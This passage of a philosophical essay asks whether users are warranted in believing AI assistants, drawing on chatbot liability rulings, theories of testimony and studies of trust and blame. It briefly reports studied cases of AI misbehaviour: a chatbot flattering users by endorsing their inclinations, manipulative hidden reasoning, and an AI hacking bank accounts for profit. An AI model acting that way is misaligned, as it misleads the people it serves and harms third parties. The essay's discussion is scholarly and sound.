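The difficulty disappears if a pharmacist asks the assistant about the medicines, checks the answer in a database of drug interactions and then tells the user that they are safe to take together. He has considered this claim, knows it is true and is telling her so himself. Whether the assistant can testify no longer matters, just as it doesn't matter whether the database can.

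Suppose instead that the pharmacist repeats the assistant's answer to a customer without checking it. He has still told her, and she has as much right to complain if he is wrong as she would if he had checked, but her belief is much less well supported. Say the assistant gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. If the pharmacist checks every answer and approves 940 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, about 99% of what he passes on is true. If he passes everything on, the figure is 95%, the same as if his customers had asked the assistant themselves.

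The user can't tell from the pharmacist's "yes" which of these he has done. She can ask him how he knows, and a pharmacist who checked will have a better answer than one who didn't. This is one advantage of having a person vouch for the AI's output over having a promise of compensation, but only for users who ask.

### Whose words the courts think they are

Several courts have had to decide who answers for an AI system's false statements.

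| Case | What the system told people | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) | A customer could claim a bereavement fare after his trip | The customer | The airline had to compensate him |
| Walters v. OpenAI (2025) | A lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | The radio host | OpenAI won |
| Hamburg, on xAI's Grok (2025) | A false claim about an association, Campact | The association | Preliminary injunction against xAI |
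| Hamm, on a clinic's chatbot (2026) | Two doctors were specialists in aesthetic surgery or medicine | A consumer association | Injunction against the clinic's company |
| Munich, on Google's AI Overviews (2026) | A publisher was known for dubious business practices | The publisher and a related company | Preliminary injunction against Google on most points |

Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, close to the excuse Nickel imagined in 2013. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the suggestion. edmontontech, in *We like big bots, and we don't like lies!*, calls the ruling a precedent, though such tribunals don't bind other courts. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares it with the Hamm ruling, which also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.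 v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The clinic's company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody had chosen its particular answers, and that it had been trained only on the company's own web pages, which did not contain the error. The court held that this made no difference, because the company had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over it, as it showed by easily fixing the fault afterwards. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

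The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), distinguished Google's AI summaries from its ordinary search results, which only direct people to other people's statements. One summary had connected a publisher with other companies, and because none of the linked pages made that connection, the court treated the claim as Google's own. LG Hamburg (2025) likewise held that xAI had made Grok's claims its own by presenting them on an account it ran on X. The Hamburg ruling was a preliminary injunction (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*).

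These rulings show that a company can be answerable for a sentence nobody there considered, but not that the company gave users a reason to believe it. The Munich court applied a rule that made Google responsible regardless of fault, so Google could be liable for a false statement even if its system were almost always right. The courts were also dealing with allegedly false answers, whereas the question of whether a user is warranted in believing an answer arises even when the answer is true.

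The complainants in the Hamburg and Munich cases were the subjects of the false statements, and they could have sued even if no reader had believed them. Only Moffatt had asked the question himself and relied on the answer, so his case is the closest of the five to the right of complaint that assurance theorists describe. He had also asked about the airline's own fares. Air Canada knew its rules, and the clinic knew its doctors' qualifications, so each could have vouched for a correct answer on good grounds. The developer of a general assistant has no such special knowledge of the user's medicines.

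### What a disclaimer takes back

Developers of general assistants mostly decline to vouch for particular answers. In 2025 OpenAI displayed a warning under its chat window that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Anthropic and Google showed similar warnings for Claude and Gemini. OpenAI also told users in its terms of use to check the output's accuracy themselves, and not to rely on it as their sole source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice.

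Whether this cancels an assurance depends on what the company takes back. A pharmacist who says "They're safe together, but I won't pay if I'm wrong" has still told the user that they are safe. He has limited his liability, but she can still demand his reasons. If he says "They're safe together, but don't take my word for it", he has withdrawn his assurance and left her with evidence of what he thinks. OpenAI's advice not to rely on the output is more like the second remark.

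However, companies also communicate through their products and marketing. A writer in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that the scope of a chatbot's duty of care will depend heavily on how its provider represents it, and that marketing it as an "intelligent assistant" might imply a service comparable to a human secretary's. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) draws an analogy with apparent authority, the doctrine that someone can bind a company without its permission if the company's conduct leads others to reasonably infer that permission was given. By the same reasoning, a company that presents its assistant as a source of answers may appear to vouch for them, whatever its terms say.

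Courts disagree about how much ordinary users discount what they read. In the Walters case, ChatGPT gave the false account to a journalist, who didn't believe it. The Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings in finding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. It also held that Walters hadn't shown negligence. In Hamm, the clinic's company argued that consumers know they have to check a chatbot's answers. The court replied that many people trust computers more than humans because they think machines make fewer mistakes, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted.

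Google made a similar argument in Munich, pointing to the links beside its summaries. LG München I answered that a company doesn't normally escape liability for a statement just because readers could check it. In the same way, a person falsely described on a front page can have a claim against the publisher even if the article inside corrects the statement, since some people read only the front page. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links. LG Hamburg had noted that Grok's own description of its statements as based on facts would lead users to give them extra weight.

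A general warning does little to help the user decide what to believe, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. If she follows the advice and checks the answer, her belief will rest on whatever she checked it against. The company has then left her to vouch for the answer herself, which puts her in much the same position as the students.

### Whether liability makes answers more accurate

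If companies have to pay for false answers, they have a reason to prevent them. For a user who knows this, a company's liability might be evidence that its answers are accurate, just as a pharmacist's worry about complaints might be evidence that the pharmacist's answers are.

The strength of that evidence depends on how often errors lead to successful claims. Suppose an assistant gives 200,000 wrong answers about medicines a year, one in 10,000 of these leads to a successful claim, and each claim costs the company $50,000. The company would pay $1 million a year, and halving the errors would save it $500,000. If users could seldom prove what had harmed them, and only one error in 100,000 led to a successful claim, halving the errors would save $50,000, which would pay for very little engineering.

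The company might also find it easier to limit what its chatbot says. After the consumer association complained, the clinic's company reprogrammed the chatbot to respond neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that blocked the word in its answers. The chatbot stopped misdescribing the two doctors. But the clinic had also advertised real specialists on its staff, and presumably the chatbot could no longer call them specialists either. A developer worried about medical claims could likewise make its assistant refer every question about medicines to a doctor. The assistant would then make fewer false statements, but the user would learn nothing from it about her medicines.

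Google's summaries also changed after the publisher complained, and later ones included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This helps people who search for that publisher but doesn't show how accurate the summaries are on other subjects. To use liability as evidence of accuracy, a user would need to know whether error rates fall when companies become liable, and rulings on individual statements don't measure that.

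The Hamm court did suggest one way liability could improve particular answers. It said the company should have foreseen that people considering cosmetic treatment would ask about the doctors' qualifications, and should have made sure of the answer before putting the chatbot online. A developer can likewise foresee that people will ask about common pairs of medicines. It could have pharmacists check the answers for the thousand most common pairs and make the assistant use them. Somebody would then have considered the user's question before she asked it, and the company could vouch for that answer much as her pharmacist does, though the assistant wouldn't ask about her kidneys unless the company built that in too. If she asked about a rare combination that nobody had checked, the company could still promise to compensate her for a mistake, but it would have only the assistant's general record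 to go on.

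## Where the views disagree about a user's warrant

Reductionists, reliabilists and assurance theorists often agree about a particular user. If her assistant is accurate about common medicines and she has good evidence that it is, all of them can say that she may believe its answer. They disagree when only one of these conditions holds, or when she needs somebody to answer for what she believes. The table gives their verdicts on five variations of her question.

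The assurance theorist in the last column thinks that a pharmacist can give the user his word but an AI assistant can't. She can still allow the user to believe the assistant. Hinchman and McMyler both let people treat a speaker's words as evidence, and the user can likewise rely on evidence that the assistant is usually right. But the user has then drawn her own conclusion and has to defend it herself.

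| Case | Reductionist | Reliabilist | Assurance theorist who denies AI assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist and the assistant are equally accurate | Equal warrant only if she has equally good evidence about both | Equal warrant, unless she has a defeater for one of them | The pharmacist's word gives support that the assistant's answer can't |
| Two chatbots look alike, but one is unreliable | The same verdict on both answers | Warrant only for the accurate chatbot's answer | Neither gives its word, so her evidence decides, as for the reductionist |
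| The developer replaces the model overnight | Still justified until she has reason to suspect a change | Warrant rises or falls with the new model's accuracy | As for the reductionist, though she may have a complaint against the developer |
| She reads the answer in someone else's chat log | As good as asking, if she has reason to think the log is genuine and fits her | As good as asking, if the answer is as likely to be right for her | As good as asking, on the same evidence, since nobody received an assurance |
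| A colleague challenges her | She can offer the evidence that justified her | She may have warrant even if she can't reply | She can't pass the challenge to the assistant |

### Equal accuracy

Suppose the pharmacist and the assistant are each right about 95% of questions like the user's, for people like her, and both give her the same answer. For a reliabilist, she has equal warrant to believe either of them unless she has a defeater, such as a misplaced doubt about the assistant after reading that assistants invent facts about drugs.

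On the reductionist view, the user's warrant depends on the evidence she has about each source. She probably has more about the pharmacist, who has a licence and has advised her well for years. But she could have more about the assistant if she has checked its answers for months and the pharmacist is a stranger in a town she is visiting.

The assurance theorist thinks the pharmacist's word adds something, but it is hard to say what in this example. The pharmacist may look up more answers because he could face complaints, and he may ask about her kidneys before he replies, but his 95% accuracy already includes the effects of both habits. His word therefore doesn't make his answer more likely to be true than the assistant's. It does mean that he owes her an explanation, and the views disagree about whether that supports her belief or only her complaint if the belief turns out to be false.

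### How people weigh human and AI advice

People don't seem to give a human adviser's word much more weight than an AI's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. The estimated weight on the recommendation was 0.65 when it came from an "enterprise AI" and 0.55 when it came from either a "personal AI" or a human expert. At a weight of 0.55, someone who first forecast 100 and saw a recommendation of 200 would end at 155. The confidence intervals for the enterprise AI (0.42 to 0.79) and the human (0.37 to 0.71) overlap heavily, so the real weights may not differ. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also cites growing evidence from earlier research that people use advice to the same extent whether the adviser is human or artificial.

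People's ratings of an adviser can differ from how they use its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant and some got no advice. Participants rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly a standard deviation. Yet average donations did not differ to a statistically significant degree, at £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

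In the experiment, the advice differed along with its source. The chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, and the chatbot endorsed what people were already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed their adviser was human. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone was right to follow the advice.

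Even a perfectly matched experiment would measure only how much people rely on each source. Giving the sources equal weight is sensible if they are equally accurate, but a mistake if one is much worse. Such experiments can still reveal bad reasons for trust. In Maier and colleagues' study, people thought advisers were less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with them, and agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. The results are even less informative for an assurance theorist, because someone might give the pharmacist's and the assistant's answers equal weight and still think that only the pharmacist had given his word.

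### Two chatbots that look alike

David Barnett's 2015 paper *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* describes a hearer with two informants. Sherlock is reliable and Clouseau isn't, but the hearer's evidence doesn't favour either of them. He believes what Sherlock tells him about one matter and what Clouseau tells him about another.

Suppose the user installs two medical chatbots with similar designs and reviews, and checks neither. One is right 95% of the time and the other 60%. The more accurate one tells her that her two medicines are safe together, and the less accurate one tells her to take a third medicine with food. Both answers happen to be true, and she believes both. A reliabilist will usually say that only her belief about the two medicines has warrant.

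Barnett objects that to call a belief justified is partly to recommend holding it. The reliabilist is then recommending that the user believe one chatbot and withhold belief from the other. Doing so would be flagrantly irrational, since she has no reason to think either more credible. Nobody ought to be irrational, so Barnett concludes that the two beliefs must be equally justified. His main target is the view that a speaker's justification passes to the hearer, but he points out that reliabilists give the same uneven verdicts, about fuel gauges and thermometers as well as people. His argument therefore applies to chatbots whether or not they testify.

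A reliabilist could reply that justification has nothing to do with what it is rational for someone to believe. Barnett answers that few reliabilists go that far. Most accept that strong evidence against a reliable source defeats a hearer's warrant, because they don't want to approve of beliefs that are irrational from the hearer's own perspective. But this condition applies to beliefs one at a time, so it doesn't rule out combinations of beliefs that are irrational together.

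Reliabilists could also reply by describing the user's method more broadly, as believing medical chatbots that look like these. Both beliefs then come from the same method, which is right 77.5% of the time if she uses the two chatbots equally. Barnett mentions this reply but suspects that similar cases will arise however reliabilists describe methods. The broader description also conflicts with the rule of narrowing the description until the error rate stops changing, under which the two chatbots would count as separate processes.

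Barnett's argument is convincing about what to advise the user, because she can't act on a difference she can't notice, but it is less damaging to reliabilism as an account of knowledge. Barnett himself finds it very plausible that a speaker's reasons can affect whether the hearer gains knowledge, and a reliabilist can say the same about a chatbot's accuracy. If warrant is what makes a true belief a candidate for knowledge, the user may have it for one answer and lack it for the other, even though it was equally reasonable to believe both. Part of the dispute over whether reliability is enough comes from using "warrant" both for what she should believe and for whether she ends up knowing.

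The case doesn't show that she needs a track record, either. Barnett allows that people might have a default entitlement to think their sources reliable, which would justify both beliefs without any evidence. His argument is also a problem for some assurance theorists. If two pharmacists seem equally trustworthy but one is a fraud, Hinchman has to say that only the honest one's word gives the user warrant, and Barnett rejects uneven verdicts of this kind.

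### Credible experts that are not credible testifiers

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, Parker DuVall (2026) argues that language models can be credible experts but can't be credible "standard testifiers", meaning ordinary sources without special expertise. DuVall borrows a definition on which an expert has more evidence about a subject than most people, reasons from it more reliably and is competent as a result. DuVall considers eleven signs by which a layperson might recognise an expert, any one of which is enough for minimal credibility. DuVall thinks a language model could show eight of them, including a good track record, consistency and a willingness to say when a question lies outside its competence.

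DuVall then tests language models against three accounts of ordinary testimony. On Elizabeth Fricker's reductionism, a hearer should work out why the speaker said what she did, but the user can't judge a model's tone of voice or its motives. Non-reductionists don't ask for this, but learning that the model picks likely continuations of a text may give the user a defeater. Lackey also requires surroundings in which reliable testimony is the norm, and DuVall thinks models make too many errors to meet this condition. DuVall acknowledges that the result is odd. It is like having a physicist whom we can believe about quantum mechanics but not about the weather outside.

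One of DuVall's explanations is that the tests for expertise measure only results, whereas in the accounts of testimony it also matters how the source reaches them. If two laboratories make equally accurate predictions, but one does careful science and the other consults a magic 8-ball, DuVall thinks we ought to trust the careful one more, and perhaps shouldn't trust the other at all.

Much of the oddity seems to come from comparing different models. DuVall's expert is an idealised model working within its area of expertise, while the evidence of errors comes from actual models on many subjects. A user who has found her assistant accurate about medicines has a positive reason of the kind reductionists want, regardless of what she can tell about its motives. We distrust the 8-ball because everything we know suggests that its answers are random. If its predictions kept coming true for years,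 we would have to reconsider. In an introductory passage, DuVall puts the conclusion more mildly, saying that users can trust a model as a standard testifier but that this takes a lot of work. The arguments support this milder version better, and the owner of the two chatbots hasn't done that work.

### A new model overnight

Suppose instead that the user has checked many of her assistant's answers about medicines and has good reason to think it is right 95% of the time. Overnight, the developer replaces the model with one that is right only 80% of the time. The name and design stay the same, and nobody tells her. In the morning she asks about her two medicines and gets a true answer.

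A reductionist can say that she is as justified as she was the day before, because her evidence hasn't changed. A reliabilist who requires 90% accuracy will say that she lost her warrant overnight. On this view, if she had asked the same question the previous evening and got the same answer, her belief would have been warranted, even though nothing in her experience would have been different. If the new model were more accurate, the reliabilist could say that she had gained warrant without noticing.

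Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, argue that users should match their trust to a system's trustworthiness, but struggle to do so when they can't see its data or how it works. A silent replacement makes this harder, but a user who knows that developers often replace their models still has some evidence, and a reductionist should expect her to allow for it. Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has been replaced since her last check, and that a replacement would be right 80% of the time. Her estimate of the assistant's accuracy should then fall from 95% to 93.5%. If the developer had announced the change and she had ignored the announcement, she might also have a normative defeater.

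Whether that small reduction matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose she could check the answer in a database that is always right. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the trouble of checking. If the worst outcome is a drowsy afternoon, ten times as bad as the trouble of checking, she can accept any error rate below 10%, so she needn't check under either her old estimate of 5% or her new one of 6.5%. If the harm is 16 times as bad as checking, the limit is 6.25%. Her old estimate is still below that but her new one is above it, so the possibility of a silent replacement is enough to make checking worthwhile.

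If a mistake could put the user in hospital, and a hospital stay would be 100 times as bad as having to check, she needs an error rate below 1%. The assistant and the pharmacist are each 95% accurate, so neither meets that standard. Her right to complain to the pharmacist doesn't help, because it won't make the medicines safer. But she can tell him how much depends on the answer, and he can look it up before he replies. An assistant that searches a good database when she explains the stakes would give her the same protection.

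Philosophers disagree about whether higher stakes reduce a user's warrant. Some think that knowing something takes stronger support when more depends on it. On this view, a user could know her medicines are safe if a mistake would make her drowsy, but not know it if a mistake would put her in the hospital. Others think she has the same warrant in both situations but shouldn't act on it when the stakes are high.

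### An answer in someone else's chat log

Suppose the user didn't ask the question herself but finds, on a shared tablet, the answer the assistant gave her brother last week about the same two medicines. Theorists disagree about whether someone who overhears an assurance meant for another person has less support for her belief. If assistants can't give assurance, that disagreement doesn't arise here, because her brother has no special claim on the assistant that she lacks.

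The log may still be a worse guide for her, as an answer overheard at the pharmacy can be. Her brother may have told the assistant that he is 25 and healthy, or the assistant may have stored this from an earlier conversation that doesn't appear on the screen. If the answer fits him but not her, reliabilists will count the mismatch against her warrant whether or not she knows about it, while reductionists will ask what reason she has to think the answer applies to her.

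People also choose which logs to share. Suppose the medicines are not safe together, and each time it is asked, the assistant has an independent 10% chance of saying they are. Somebody who wants a "yes" asks up to five times, stops when he gets one and posts only that conversation. He has about a 41% chance of getting a wrong answer to post. A reader who knows the assistant's usual error rate would badly underestimate the risk. But a complete log can be better evidence than a single answer, because it may show whether the assistant kept to its answer when her brother objected.

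### When a colleague asks how she knows

At work, the user tells a colleague that two medicines they both take are safe to take together. He asks how she knows. She heard it from the assistant, so she replies that the AI said so. If the pharmacist had told her, she could have referred him to the pharmacist.

John McDowell distinguishes a justification from an excuse, and Sparrow and Flenady apply this distinction to people who vouch for machines. On this distinction, the user's reply is at best an excuse. *A justification for excuses* mentions the example of driving off in someone else's car without consent or any overriding reason. If the driver honestly mistook the car for his own, he has an excuse, but taking it was still not justified. To justify her claim, the user would have to give reasons for relying on the assistant.

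The same words can therefore begin a justification. If the user adds that she has checked dozens of the assistant's answers about common medicines and found no errors, her colleague has something to assess. A reductionist will say that she needed this evidence before she believed the answer and is now only sharing it. A reliabilist will say that she may know the medicines are safe even if she has no reply. All three theorists will agree that her warrant is in danger if her colleague goes beyond asking and gives her a reason for doubt, for instance that this assistant often confuses one of the drugs with another.

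The distinction also gives reliabilists a further reply about the two chatbots. Clayton Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, thinks a better grasp of excuses would clarify the intuitions behind such disputes. A reliabilist could say that the user isn't justified in believing the inaccurate chatbot but has an excellent excuse, because she couldn't have known it was inaccurate. This explains why it seems unfair to criticise her. It doesn't fully answer Barnett, since it would still be irrational for her to believe only the accurate chatbot.

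The colleague's challenge is the best test of whether answerability supports a belief. Like Frost in the library example, the pharmacist may turn out to have no grounds. The user's ability to refer people to him indicates that her belief has grounds only to the extent that answerable people usually have them, and his 95% in the example of equal accuracy already reflects that. With the assistant, she loses a division of labour. She can leave a pharmacist to defend his own claim, but she has to find the evidence for an assistant's claim herself, by looking into its record or checking the claim against a leaflet. She has also told her colleague something on her own word, so her colleague can complain to her if it is false.

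### Who people blame

Research on blame suggests that many people would hold her partly responsible. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered scenarios in which an AI system behaved badly. In every scenario, some of them blamed the user, most often for not understanding the system's limits. Others blamed the programmer or developer. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbots' apologies after errors, is closer to the case of a false answer. Its participants distinguished between blaming the code, the programmer and the company.

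People also blame the system itself. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) asked participants about manipulative behaviour by chatbots. In a scenario about hidden reasoning, 13 held the model responsible, 11 the company and two the user. Some thought companies used disclaimers to deflect blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Blame ratings averaged 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user, but the comparison didn't include the company.

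In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied who gets this blame when the system can't bear it. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms, such as lost data or a leaked manuscript, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

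In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than the company once the AI was excluded. Much of this could come from people scaling up everyone else's share in proportion. Even allowing for that, 27% of the verdicts moved extra blame onto the user or the victim. One juror had assigned 40% to the company and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%.

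Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used assigned the AI barely more fault, if any, so we shouldn't conclude that a third of people regard AI systems as able to answer for what they say. Sparrow and Flenady can also reply that people may blame a machine even when it makes no sense to do so. The tendency to blame users fits the view that the burden of defence rests on them, but it doesn't show that their beliefs lacked warrant. People may blame someone when a source that is right 99% of the time fails her, although she had excellent reason to believe it, and they won't blame someone who believes a coin toss and happens to be right.

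An experiment that bore more directly on warrant would describe a listener who hears the same false statement about two medicines, from a pharmacist in one version and from an equally accurate AI assistant in the other. Participants would judge separately who was to blame, who owed the listener an explanation, and how good her reasons were for believing the statement before anyone knew it was false. If they thought her reasons equally good in both versions but said that only the pharmacist owed her an explanation, they would be treating answerability as separate from support for her belief.
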